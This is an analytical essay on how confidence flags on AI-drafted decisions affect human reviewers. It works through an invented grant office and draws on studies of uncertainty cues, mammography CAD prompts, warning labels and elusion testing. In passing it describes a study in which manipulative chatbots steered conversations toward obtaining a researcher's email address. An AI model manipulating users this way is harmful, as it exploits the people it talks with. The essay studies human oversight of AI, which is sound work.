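Red shading made people agree with the model more often, 73.0 percent of the time compared with 67.4 percent for the group without uncertainty information. Agreement with wrong answers also rose, from about half to nearly 60 percent. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level cues reassure readers. When only a few words are red, readers may assume that someone has already checked the rest.

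The diagram, by contrast, left agreement unchanged but cut the share of questions on which people clicked a link from 55.7 to 31.8 percent, and the share on which they searched the web from 34.2 to 24.7 percent. Villavicencio and colleagues think people treated the diagram as a check and saw less need for an outside source. One participant skipped verification because the AI seemed to have summarized all the key information.

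The diagram reduced searching on right answers but not on wrong ones, which is what a selective design should achieve. People with the diagram searched on 34 percent of the questions the model got wrong and 16 percent of those it got right, while the group without uncertainty information showed no significant difference between the two. But people with the diagram still accepted about half of the wrong answers, as did people with no cues at all. Overall accuracy was between 62 and 66 percent in every group, with no significant differences.

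So even well-aimed checking didn't produce corrections. One participant reported checking carefully with web searches and feeling very confident, but got half the questions right, the score expected from guessing. The questions were designed to be hard for laypeople, and someone with medical training might have made better use of the same searches.

### Waiting out a pause

A forced pause gives people time but doesn't ensure that they use it to think. *Who Thinks First?* compared a pause with a work requirement. In the experiment, 398 people wrote a short essay on the four-day workweek from four summaries of evidence. One group had no AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot. The other two groups started with a tutoring assistant and later gained access to one that would write text for them.

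In the group that had to do some work first, the writing assistant unlocked once the participant's draft contained a position and at least one claim supporting it. A language model judged whether the draft met this requirement, and a progress ring showed how close it was. In the other group, the assistant unlocked after the same number of minutes as it had for a matched person in the first group, whatever the participant had written.

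Of the 107 people who had to engage, 98 met the condition. In the timed group, 60 people received the unlock before they submitted their essays, and 38 of them had not yet written a position and a supporting claim. Sixteen had written nothing. They may have been reading the summaries, but the software could not detect whether they were reading or idle.

Afterwards, without AI help, everyone judged eight AI-written passages based on the same summaries. Four misreported the evidence or drew conclusions it didn't support.

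| | Ordinary chatbot | Timed unlock | Unlock through engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent writing | 23.3 min | 27.6 min | 28.0 min |
| Time spent judging passages | 22.2 min | 20.3 min | 17.4 min |
| Flaws found and correctly classified | 38.3% | 44.7% | 44.2% |

People who had to engage first judged the passages significantly faster than either of the other groups, and the total time for both tasks was about the same in every group. Doing some of the thinking early seems to have made the later checking faster, but it did not make people better at finding flaws. The differences in the last row were not statistically significant, and overall accuracy ranged only from 61.6 to 66.4 percent across the four groups. The engagement group correctly named the type of error in 90 percent of the flaws they found, against 78 percent for the ordinary chatbot group, but these percentages cover different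 sets of flaws.

The comparison with the timed group also has weaknesses. The researchers recruited that group later instead of assigning people to it at random, and a software fault stopped its timer at 20 minutes, so 14 people never got the unlock they were due. The experiment did not use a trigger either, since everyone in a group faced the same obstacle.

To get similar engagement with a flagged grant file, the software could add a step that the clerk can't complete without opening the right document, such as entering the annual income shown on the payslip before the draft appears. The software would then compare the clerk's figure with its own. A clerk could still copy the number without wondering whether the payslip is out of date, but a mismatch would expose a misread income even if the clerk weren't thinking about it. The office would learn more from this step than from making the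 clerk wait 30 seconds.

### Catch rates on low-confidence cases

None of this measures how often reviewers catch errors in the cases that a confidence trigger flags. The closest figures come from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assembled 1,886 questions that tested factual knowledge, reasoning, reading of long texts and detection of deceptive AI behavior. They put the questions to GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people recruited online, who could use the web.

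On the 952 questions in the main test, the AI was right 68.9 percent of the time, and the majority answer of three or more people was right 49.9 percent of the time. The AI was wrong and the majority was right on only 8.9 percent of the questions, so human review could have corrected at most that share, even if a trigger had found every such question.

Xu and colleagues then took the questions on which the AI was least confident, roughly the bottom tenth from most of their sources, and used 122 of these for testing. The trigger worked reasonably well, since the AI was wrong on 76 of them, or 62 percent, twice its usual error rate. New participants answered these questions with one of two kinds of help:

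- In the top-two version, they saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. The second answer works somewhat like a counter-argument, because it makes a case for a rival to the first.
- In the subtask version, the AI split the question into smaller ones and proposed an answer to each. Participants had to supply their own answers where its confidence was below 80 percent, and the AI then combined everything into a final answer.

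| | No help | Top-two answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the AI was right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| Right answers where the AI was wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |

Seeing two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant, with a plausible range from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 13. On those questions people adopted an AI suggestion 61 percent of the time, although the researchers had selected the questions because the AI was unsure of them. People also tended to settle on the first answer, even when the second was right.

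Rejecting the AI's suggestion didn't help much either. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who rejected its suggestion were right 28.9 percent of the time, compared with 22.0 percent for those who adopted it. Those who adopted it could still be right, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. Much of the literature on overreliance treats rejecting a wrong answer as success, but an office doesn't benefit from replacing one wrong decision with another.

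These figures can be used in the office's rule, but with some caution, because the participants chose between two answers instead of reviewing one draft. The catch rate is 24.6 percent and the false-correction rate is 39.1 percent. With 62 percent of the cases wrong, a hundred reviews would correct about 15.3 errors and create 14.7, a net reduction of 0.6. The net reduction would have to be two errors for the reviews to be worthwhile at the costs assumed earlier. Giving people the same questions with no AI answer would have added about nine errors per hundred questions.

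Grant clerks should do better than these participants, because the participants were laypeople, some of the questions were graduate-level science, and GPT-5-mini did much better than they did on average. But the result shows that a trigger can correctly identify doubtful cases and still send them to people who can't improve the answers.

In a collection of factual questions, all 12 that people got right and the AI got wrong needed a single lookup, such as finding the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. The AI usually did better when a question needed several linked facts. In transcripts of manipulative chatbots, people noticed social tricks, such as a conversation that drifted toward getting a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats such as suspicious links. In a third set, people beat the AI at spotting behavior that resembled everyday fraud.

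Help also worked best where it made an answer easier to verify. The AI's suggestions were useful on long texts because readers then knew which passage to look for. On tedious tasks, such as evaluating a deeply nested true-or-false expression, people took a wrong suggestion as a shortcut and skipped reasoning they could have done themselves. Across the larger set of 191 low-confidence questions, the majority adopted a correct suggestion on 24 questions that people had missed when working alone, and wrong suggestions misled the majority on 15 questions it would have answered correctly unaided.

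Subtasks helped with chains of facts, where a person could look up each flagged step. People using subtasks answered 55 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 45 percent for people without help and 30 percent for the AI, although there were at most 30 such questions. Subtasks didn't help with the deception transcripts. The AI divided a conversation about gardening into questions about gardening, so none of the steps covered whether the chatbot was behaving suspiciously. A flag on part of an answer can only direct attention to the parts the AI lists.

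### When the AI gives no answer

Selective abstention is the most demanding for the clerk, who has no draft to fall back on. Whether it improves judgment depends partly on how people interpret the missing draft. In experiments with wildlife conservation data, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) found that people became significantly more accurate when the system told them it had deferred but didn't show its prediction. By contrast, the clinicians described earlier missed more conditions when the AI deferred.

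The difference may come from how much the systems withheld. Jabbour and colleagues note that the earlier work used tasks with a single answer, so people saw either all of the AI's input or none. Clinicians in their study judged three possible diagnoses for each patient and could see a prediction for one while the AI deferred on another. A missing prediction is easier to read as "no" when another diagnosis has a "yes". Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it gives the office a reason to withhold a whole draft instead of leaving one field blank.

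Abstention can also change how people treat the advice they receive later. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues recruited 600 people and analyzed the 455 who passed their checks. Each person made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or a retirement plan. For each decision, they picked an option and rated their confidence before reading the AI's message, and could then change their choice.

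One group received advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would give advice when it judged that its input would help, and on two of the middle four decisions the screen showed only "No advice available." In fact the software chose those two at random. On the last two decisions, the AI always advised people in both groups to take a good option they hadn't chosen, and Wolczynski and colleagues counted how many switched to it.

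| Self-rated financial skill | Advice on every decision | Advice on some decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30 percent of participants | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two rows in how people responded to abstention was statistically significant, but the fall among people with lower self-ratings was not significant on its own. How skilled people thought they were predicted their response, but their actual accuracy on the first attempt did not.

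Among the self-rated experts, abstention mostly prevented a decline in accepting advice. When their first choice was poor, the two groups accepted advice at similar rates before the treatment began, 61 and 57 percent. Afterwards, acceptance was 67 percent in the group with abstention and 41 percent in the group that received advice every time. Experts also reported less mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained, 2.1 on a five-point scale compared with 2.6. Wolczynski and colleagues explain the effect by this lower burden, because weighing an AI's opinion against one's own on every case is tiring. But their own analysis attributes only about 2 of the effect's 15 percentage points to reduced burden, leaving most of it unexplained.

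Because the abstentions were random, the experiment measures how people respond to an adviser that is sometimes silent. It doesn't test a good trigger, which would withhold advice that was likely to be wrong. The advice was also always sound, so accepting it could never make a decision worse. In the grant office, where some drafts are wrong, a clerk who becomes more receptive to drafts will also accept more of the wrong ones unless the trigger has removed them. In an exploratory analysis, self-rated experts with the selective adviser also made better final decisions, which is encouraging but depends on the advice always being sound.

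### Where a flag pays

A flag helps only when the reviewer knows, or can look up, something the AI got wrong. Correcting an error takes effort, but effort can't replace missing knowledge. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Like a judge predicting reoffending, the participants had nothing to check the recommendations against, whereas people in the maze experiments could check any route by tracing it.

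Suppose the office sorts its 100 flagged drafts by the reason for the doubt. In 40 of them, the system had trouble reading a document in the file, and 12 of these drafts are wrong. In the other 60, the file doesn't settle the question, such as whether an applicant's partner has really moved out, and 18 are wrong. The error rate is 30 percent in both groups. In the first group, clerks can open the document, and they catch 80 percent of the errors. In the second, they can only think harder, and they catch 10 percent. In both groups, they also make 5 percent of the correct drafts wrong. Suppose also that one wrong decision is as bad as the burden of 50 reviews.

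| | Doubt about a document in the file | Doubt that the file can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts flagged | 40 | 60 |
| Errors corrected | 9.6 | 1.8 |
| Errors created | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Cost of reviews, in wrong decisions | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Net gain, in wrong decisions avoided | 7.4 | −1.5 |

The office would do better without flags on the 60 files, although those files are as likely to be wrong as the other 40. A longer pause or a required reason wouldn't help, since neither adds information to the file. A letter asking the applicant for a tenancy agreement or a council tax bill might add some, and a flag that prompted the clerk to send one would be more useful than a flag that prompted the clerk to be careful.

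## Errors in cases that were not flagged

Of the grant office's 900 unflagged drafts, 20 are still wrong, an error rate of 2.2 percent instead of 5 percent. By the earlier calculation, a ten-minute reading of one of them is worth only 40 seconds of the clerk's time, down from a minute and a half. A missing flag is therefore evidence that a draft is correct, and the reasoning that justifies effort on flagged drafts also predicts less effort on unflagged ones.

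How much less a clerk checks unflagged drafts depends on how good the clerk thinks the trigger is. If it finds only 30 percent of the errors, 35 wrong drafts remain among the 900, and reading each draft is worth 70 seconds of the clerk's time. A clerk who knew that would check only a little less than before. But clerks don't know the trigger's sensitivity unless someone measures it and tells them, and a clerk who assumes that it finds nearly every error has no reason to read unflagged drafts.

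### Complying with flags and relying on silence

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, described this problem long before offices used AI to draft decisions. Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance with a warning system, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance on it, which means holding back when the alarm is silent. Calling the second "reliance on silence" here avoids confusion with overreliance on AI.

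People can stop responding to a warning system's alarms and still assume all is well when it is quiet. A family whose smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast soon stops getting up to look, but still sleeps soundly when the alarm is quiet.

False alarms tend to weaken compliance with flags, and missed events tend to weaken reliance on the absence of a flag, provided that people find out about them. In the grant office, the clerk discovers a false alarm by finishing the review of a flagged draft and finding it correct, as happens with 70 of the 100 flagged drafts. The clerk learns of a missed error only if the household appeals, and so sees plenty of evidence that flags can be wrong but hardly any that unflagged drafts can be.

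Much of the evidence comes from breast screening, where radiologists have used computer-aided detection (CAD) since the late 1990s. CAD software places marks, called prompts, on areas of a mammogram that might show cancer. The early systems placed many of them. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008) used such software on about 10,000 mammograms taken at two British centers in 1996. In a sample of mammograms from healthy women, 64 percent had at least one prompt. The software correctly marked 80 of the 85 cancers that the original screening had found.

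These counts give a rough estimate of how informative a prompt was. About 8 women in 1,000 had a cancer that the original screening found, compared with about 13 in 1,000 among women with a prompt and at most 1.4 in 1,000 among women without one. A prompt raised the odds only a little, while its absence cut them to a sixth or less. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) suggest for this reason that a missing prompt is often more informative than a prompt. Citing Meyer's work, they add that someone who fails to act because no alarm sounded hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since checking everything has drawbacks too.

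Researchers in Chicago reported at a conference that eight radiologists had dismissed 70 percent of the correct prompts, according to Diagnostic Imaging. People can therefore dismiss a system's flags and still rely heavily on it when it flags nothing, so an office whose clerks dismiss flags shouldn't conclude that the absence of a flag has no effect on them.

Unflagged errors are also harder to find for a clerk who does look. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools. Observers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything seem to stop searching sooner and to need more convincing before they report a find. A better trigger leaves fewer errors among the unflagged drafts, so it also makes each remaining error easier to miss. Reading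 a case file isn't visual search, however, so the percentages would probably be different.

### When flags lose more errors than they gain

Whether the office gains overall depends on how the errors it catches because of flags compare with those it misses because of their absence. Let s be the trigger sensitivity, c the catch rate on flagged errors, q the catch rate on unflagged errors and c0 the catch rate in an office with no flags at all. Flags catch more errors when

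s × c + (1 − s) × q > c0

Suppose that without flags the clerk skims every file and corrects 30 percent of the 50 errors, or 15. With flags, the clerk reads the flagged files closely and corrects 60 percent of the errors in them.

If the trigger finds 60 percent of the errors, the clerk sees 30 of them flagged and corrects 18. That is more than the 15 corrected without flags, even if the clerk never opens another file. If the trigger finds only 30 percent, the clerk sees 15 errors flagged and corrects 9. The clerk then has to correct 6 of the other 35 to match the old total, so flagging leaves more errors uncorrected if the catch rate on unflagged drafts falls from 30 percent to below about 17 percent.

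Flags can't reduce the total number of errors corrected when s is at least c0/c, which is one half in this example. Most of the triggers described earlier find only around 40 percent of the errors. At 40 percent, the clerk corrects 12 flagged errors and needs to correct 3 of the remaining 30 to match the total without flags. Flags therefore still help as long as q stays above 10 percent, which allows for a large drop in checking but not a complete one.

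The formula counts only corrected errors and leaves out the clerk's time and the right drafts that the clerk spoils. It also has to be used with care when the trigger finds mostly easy errors, which the clerk might have caught anyway. The fair comparison is then between the same errors with and without flags. If f is the catch rate without flags on the errors the trigger finds, and u is the catch rate without flags on those it misses, flags catch more errors when

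s × (c − f) > (1 − s) × (u − q)

The left side is the gain on flagged errors and the right side is the loss on unflagged ones. An office can measure c from its flagged files. To learn f, u or q, it has to know which files were wrong, including those that nobody questioned. Researchers have avoided this problem by using cases with known outcomes.

### Cancers that the computer left unmarked

Three teams compared how radiologists and other trained readers performed with and without CAD prompts, using archived screening mammograms from women whose cancer status was later known.

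Alberdi and colleagues chose 60 sets of mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, on which the software had done unusually badly. It marked the cancer correctly in ten of the 30 cancer cases, marked only the wrong places in eleven and marked nothing in nine. Twenty readers judged the mammograms with prompts and missed far more cancers than expected. The researchers then had 19 other readers judge the same cases without prompts.

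Stephen Taplin and colleagues in Seattle had the same 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms with and without prompts, in sessions six months apart, according to Patient Care Online's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*.

Ciatto, Rosselli Del Turco and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, gave 19 Italian radiologists 120 mammograms that screening had passed as normal. Thirty-one of the women developed cancer within two years. The radiologists read all the mammograms first without CAD prompts, then with them one or two weeks later.

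| Study | Readers | Unmarked cancers noticed without prompts | Unmarked cancers noticed with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | Different people in each condition | 46% | 21% |
| Taplin's study, from Patient Care Online | Same people, six months apart | 37.4% | 30.1% |
| Ciatto and colleagues | Same people, prompts always second | 25% | 10% |

All three studies found that when readers could see the computer's prompts, they noticed fewer of the cancers it had left unmarked. The size of this effect and the quality of the evidence vary a great deal.

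The largest absolute drop comes from the study with the weakest comparison. Alberdi and colleagues couldn't assign readers at random because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers with prompts also did worse on correctly marked cancers (81 percent against 90), although that difference wasn't statistically significant, and they recalled fewer healthy women. They may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. Still, a 9-point gap on marked cancers doesn't account for a 25-point gap on unmarked ones. After the researchers removed six cancers that were probably invisible on the films, readers noticed 54 percent of unmarked cancers without prompts and 33 percent with them, a gap of 21 points.

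Those readers also had an outdated idea of the software. They had all used it in an earlier trial, where it missed about three cancers in ten, and nobody told them that it missed two in three in the new set. Ten of the twenty readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion as before, and five found the prompts more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting. The same thing would happen in an office if its trigger got worse after the applications changed and nobody told the clerks.

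Taplin's study is the most trustworthy of the three because every radiologist served as their own comparison, and it found the smallest loss. It also shows that the gain on marked cases can be very small. Radiologists noticed 82.7 percent of the marked cancers without prompts and 83.1 percent with them. Since they lost 7.3 points on unmarked cancers, the software would have had to mark about 95 percent of the cancers to break even. Overall, the radiologists found 63.2 percent of the cancers that appeared within a year without the software and 62 percent with it.

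Ciatto and colleagues report a much better result for the software, with the share of cancers noticed rising from 32.2 to 42.1 percent. But this result depends on how they counted. If a radiologist suspected a cancer in the first reading and dropped the suspicion in the second, the researchers still counted it as noticed, because the manufacturer meant the software to add recalls and never to cancel them. On the cancers that the software left unmarked, radiologists voiced 77 suspicions without prompts and only 31 with them. If those 46 lost suspicions count against the software, the share of cancers noticed with prompts is at most 34.3 percent, and most of the gain disappears. The session with prompts always came second, so some of the drop in suspicions may have had another cause, such as readers growing less cautious on a repeat viewing.

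The counting rule would still be a sensible working rule. If the clerk recorded any doubts before seeing whether a draft had a flag, and the office followed up every recorded doubt, a missing flag couldn't lead anyone to drop a suspicion.

The remedy depends on whether a missing prompt makes people look less or changes their minds about what they see. Alberdi and colleagues think both happened. Some readers probably searched unmarked films less thoroughly. Others seem to have spotted an ambiguous abnormality, found no prompt on it and decided it was harmless. The earlier trial fits the second explanation. Readers who were unsure about a healthy woman when they worked without prompts were more likely to decide correctly when they had them, which shows that people are often right to be reassured when a prompt is absent. The office's equivalent is a clerk who notices an odd payslip, sees no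 flag and signs. Asking that clerk to spend longer on the file wouldn't help, because the clerk has already seen the problem.

### Better triggers and worse ones

The effect of cues depends largely on their accuracy. *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng et al., 2001) tested this with seven radiologists, who each read 209 digitized mammograms under five conditions. One condition had no cues. In the other four, the cues marked either 90 or 50 percent of the abnormalities, with either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The most accurate cues improved the radiologists' performance significantly. Performance fell as the cues became less accurate, and less accurate cues also made radiologists miss more abnormalities in areas that were not cued.

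*Detecting abnormalities in noncued areas of digitized mammograms* (Poller, Zheng and colleagues, 2002) reports a companion experiment in which one reader ignored every cued region and searched only the rest of the image. The reader found 76 percent of the abnormalities when there were no cues and between 43 and 60 percent of the uncued ones in the other versions, and did worse when there were more false marks. The experiment had only one reader, and the uncued abnormalities in the last four versions were a subset of the full set that may have been harder to find. Still, the result for false marks suggests that badly placed flags take attention away from the rest of the case as well as wasting time on the flagged part. Poller and colleagues conclude that with a poor system the losses in uncued areas might cancel the gains in cued ones, which is the trade-off in the break-even formula.

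An average can also hide gains for some people and losses for others. The trial that Alberdi and colleagues started from tested 50 readers on 180 cases, including 60 cancers, and found no significant effect of prompts on either cancers or healthy women. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) analyzed the same data by reader skill and case difficulty. With prompts, the 44 weaker readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six strongest readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 hardest. The loss was measured on only six people and 15 cancers, and the researchers chose the groups after the trial. If the pattern holds elsewhere, though, an office that gives flags to everyone risks making its best clerks miss errors that nobody else would have caught.

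Studies of routine practice don't show whether computer-aided detection (CAD) makes radiologists miss more of the cancers it leaves unmarked. NEJM Clinician summarizes an analysis of 1.6 million American mammograms taken at 90 centers from 1998 to 2006. At the 25 centers that adopted CAD, sensitivity (the share of cancers found) did not change, while the share of women called back rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. A later American study looked at 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD. According to The ASCO Post, their odds of finding a cancer were about half as high with it (odds ratio 0.53, plausible range 0.29 to 0.97). At that ratio, a radiologist who found 85 of 100 cancers unaided would find about 75 with CAD. However, the women whose mammograms were read with CAD may have differed from the others. Neither study separated marked cancers from unmarked ones, so the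 results are compatible with a loss on unmarked cancers that was offset by gains elsewhere, and also with no loss at all.

In the study by Gilbert and colleagues, radiologists recalled 82 percent of the women whose cancer had a prompt on it and 15 percent of the women whose cancer had none. Gilbert and colleagues conclude that missing prompts did not mislead the radiologists, because they still recalled 29 women in the second group. That doesn't follow, since nobody knows how many the same radiologists would have recalled without the software. Many of these cancers were found only years after the mammogram and may have been barely visible on it.

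That study used a good procedure, however. Readers examined the films and noted any abnormality before opening the prompts. They had also practiced for two months on sets in which the share of cancers fell gradually from 25 to 5 percent, so they had learned to handle prompts where cancer was rare. The reading order and training plausibly protected them, but the study couldn't test this.

These findings concern pattern-recognition software that is far less accurate than the AI now used to triage mammograms. Applying them to modern AI is an inference, although newer software also makes errors that a person could see. *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use* (Toda, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) tested a commercial deep-learning product on chest X-rays. Twelve doctors read 200 images without the software and then again with its marks, and their scores improved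 significantly, with the largest gains among the less experienced.

The software missed 13 of the 65 abnormalities. For 12 of those 13, at least one doctor had noticed the abnormality unaided. The software found 93 percent of the distinct abnormalities and 50 percent of the obscure ones, so the ones it missed tended to be harder to spot. The product shows its marks only after the doctor has read the image. Toda and colleagues warn that doctors might overlook what the software misses if the marks were visible from the start, but they did not test this.

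### A flag on the wrong part

A trigger can also flag the right file but point to the wrong place in it. This happened with eleven cancers in Alberdi and colleagues' study, where each film had prompts but none were on the cancer. Readers noticed 66 percent of these cancers without prompts and 53 percent with them, and the gap was still 12 points after cancers that were probably invisible were removed. In the grant office, this would be a file with a yellow mark on the applicant's address and an undetected mistake in the income figure.

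Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens found the same problem earlier in experiments on military displays. People searched simulated terrain for targets while a computer pointed to some of them. The cues helped people find the cued targets. But people were more likely to miss a more important, unexpected target that had no cue when the same scene also contained a cued target. The cued target really was there, so even a correct cue narrows the search.

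Villavicencio and colleagues shaded doubtful words in medical answers red, which seems to have led readers to treat the unshaded words as already checked. Professional translators might be less prone to this, because they read every word of a text anyway. In the 2025 study *QE4PE*, Gabriele Sarti and co-authors had 42 professionals correct machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. Some worked without highlights, and others had possible errors highlighted by one of two automatic methods or by human translators. How much the highlights helped depended on the type of text, the language and the translator's speed.

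Highlights made by humans did only modestly better than automatic ones, so more accurate highlights alone wouldn't have made much difference to these professionals. The study is direct evidence about current AI output, but its main comparisons concern how useful the highlights were overall. They don't show whether translators paid less attention to errors in unhighlighted text.

### Warning labels and plain statements

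A label on one post in a social media feed can change how people read the posts without one. Gordon Pennycook and co-authors called this the implied truth effect in a 2020 paper. Fact-checkers can label only some false stories, and readers may take a missing label to mean that a story has passed a check.

In one experiment, Americans looked at true and false headlines and said which they would consider sharing. People who saw no warnings would consider sharing 29.8 percent of the false headlines. People who saw warnings on some of them would consider sharing 16.1 percent of the false headlines with a warning and 36.2 percent of those without. At these rates, warnings reduce the total sharing of false headlines only if they cover more than about 32 percent of them. Below that, the increase for headlines without warnings is larger than the decrease for those with them. This calculation assumes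 that the effects stay the same size as the share of headlines with warnings changes, which is doubtful, because a reader who rarely sees a warning has less reason to think that someone is checking everything.

Pennycook and co-authors also found that the effect disappeared when some of the true headlines carried a "true" label. Readers could then tell that nobody had checked the unlabeled headlines. The grant office could likewise mark a random sample of drafts as "checked by a colleague", so that an unmarked draft no longer looked approved.

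Not every experiment has found the effect. Katherine Clayton and co-authors tested labels such as "Disputed" and "Rated false" on nearly 3,000 Americans and found that the labels did not change people's belief in unlabeled headlines. They asked how accurate the headlines were, whereas the figures above come from asking what people would share. These experiments suggest that the effect is real in some settings but not large or dependable, and none of them involved AI output. Also, most readers see news labels for only a few seconds and have no duty to decide correctly, unlike people reviewing flagged drafts.

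People seem to treat a chatbot's unhedged answers as safe. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people 106 trivia questions about the capitals of little-known countries. Each person saw only the opening words of an AI's reply and chose between relying on it and looking up the answer later. People relied on the reply nearly 90 percent of the time, both when it began with an expression of certainty and when it began plainly, with something like "The answer is". When it began with doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90 percent of the time.

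The same paper found that in 2023 this trust was misplaced. Without special instructions, models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 expressed any degree of certainty or doubt in only 5 percent of their answers, and when researchers prompted them to do so, 47 percent of their confident answers were wrong. Newer models are much more accurate, so those percentages are out of date and a plain answer is now more likely to be right. People may well keep the habit of trusting plain answers. But the experiment doesn't show that hedges on some answers made people trust the plain ones more, because every participant saw all three kinds of reply and there was no comparison group that saw no hedges. People may trust plain answers just as much from a chatbot that never hedges.

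### When flags make people warier everywhere

Flags can also make people more wary of cases that were not flagged. In Collins and colleagues' trial of selective friction, people consulted the model less even in biology, where no friction appeared. Similarly, Clayton and co-authors found that a general warning about misleading articles, rather than labels on particular headlines, lowered belief in both false and true headlines.

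*Iffy-Or-Not* (Lim, Kim and Perrault, 2025) describes a browser extension that used a language model to highlight faulty arguments in online comments. Eighteen people tried it, and it made them more attentive to comments and more cynical about them. The implied truth effect came up only as a concern, because the study didn't measure how people judged comments without a highlight.

Being warier everywhere helps only if the unflagged cases contain enough errors to find. The model was usually right in biology, and readers are right to believe true headlines. In the grant office, 880 of the 900 unflagged drafts are correct, so a clerk who became suspicious of all of them could easily spoil more drafts than they fixed.

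Telling people about the software's limits might let an office keep the benefits of its prompts while reducing over-reliance on them. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports three laboratory experiments on this approach. In the first, participants read about either the benefits or the costs of the prompts before they started, and which one they read made no difference. In the second, a stronger warning and clearer instructions about the costs reduced over-reliance, and the third found a similar result with a rarer target. This suggests that a line in a training manual won't be enough. The experiments weren't designed to test whether a strong warning still works months later.

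People might learn more from experience than from a warning if they found out quickly when an unflagged answer was wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested this with groups of 25 people. Each person answered 50 questions and found out after every one whether the AI had been right. In the group whose AI was confident only when right and hedged only when wrong, people soon learned to rely on confident answers 99 percent of the time and on hedged ones about 1 percent of the time.

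In another group, five of the first 20 questions had confident answers that were wrong, and the last 30 were as dependable as in the first group. People in this group scored only 86 percent on the dependable questions, while the first group averaged 97 percent throughout. The five mistakes had weakened their trust in confident answers and their understanding of hedged ones, which they began to accept a little more often although all of them were wrong. People who instead saw five hedged answers that were right recovered fully and later scored 98 percent.

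A clerk who finds several errors in drafts that the trigger did not flag may therefore conclude that the flags mean little and comply with them less, as well as checking unflagged drafts more carefully.

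## Checks on the cases that were not flagged

Reviewing flagged drafts doesn't show the office how many errors its trigger misses, and appeals reveal only some of those errors, months later, so someone has to read a few unflagged drafts too. The office can also try to keep clerks alert by planting known mistakes, having them look at each file before they see whether it is flagged, or telling them how much the trigger misses.

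### Random samples

The simplest check is to draw unflagged drafts at random and read them as carefully as flagged ones. If a share r of the unflagged drafts is wrong, the chance that n randomly drawn drafts are all correct is (1 − r)^n. With r at 1 percent and n at 300, that chance is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. An office that reads 300 drafts and finds no errors can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. If a sample of another size has no errors, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of drafts read.

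Reading 300 unflagged drafts at ten minutes each would take 50 hours, about three times as long as reviewing the 100 flagged drafts. The office could instead read 30 a month, which takes five hours, and combine ten months of results to reach 300, as long as the AI system and the applications don't change much in that time.

The invented office would find errors in its sample, because 2.2 percent of its unflagged drafts are wrong. If it finds seven in 300 drafts, its best estimate of the error rate is 2.3 percent, but the true rate could be between about 1 and 5 percent, or 10 to 43 errors a month. With 30 errors a month among the flagged drafts, the trigger's sensitivity could be anywhere from 41 to 75 percent.

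These figures assume that the auditors make no mistakes. If they were no better than the reviewers in the earlier examples, they would find three or four of the seven errors and mark about 15 correct drafts as wrong. The office would then estimate the error rate at about 6 percent, nearly three times its real value. An audit therefore has to be more accurate than an ordinary review, with a second person or a phone call to confirm each suspected error.

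### The elusion test

Lawyers already sample in this way. When one side in an American lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents from a large collection, it usually finds them with search terms. The documents that no term matched, together with those that reviewers judged irrelevant, form the "null set". In an elusion test, that side reads a random sample of the null set, usually 1,000 to 2,400 documents, and hands over anything relevant. If the share of relevant documents in the sample is below an agreed level, such as 2 percent, the parties may stop searching.

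A patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL shows that a low rate can be misleading. Deal Genius had read 2,397 documents from its null set and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08 percent. O2COOL then proposed one more search term, which returned 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro, whom the court had appointed as special master to settle such disputes, took this as a reason to doubt the test and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of a further search (*Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, 2023).

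The sample had not failed. It came from about 590,000 documents, so it had only an 11 percent chance of including any of the 28. Favro estimated from the sample that about 530 relevant documents remained, and the 28 are consistent with that estimate. The low rate was misleading because relevant documents were rare overall. The disputed searches had produced only 54 documents, so if 530 remained, the searches had found less than a tenth of the relevant ones. The grant office could make the same mistake if it were satisfied with an error rate of 2.2 percent, since the 20 drafts behind that rate are 40 percent of all its errors.

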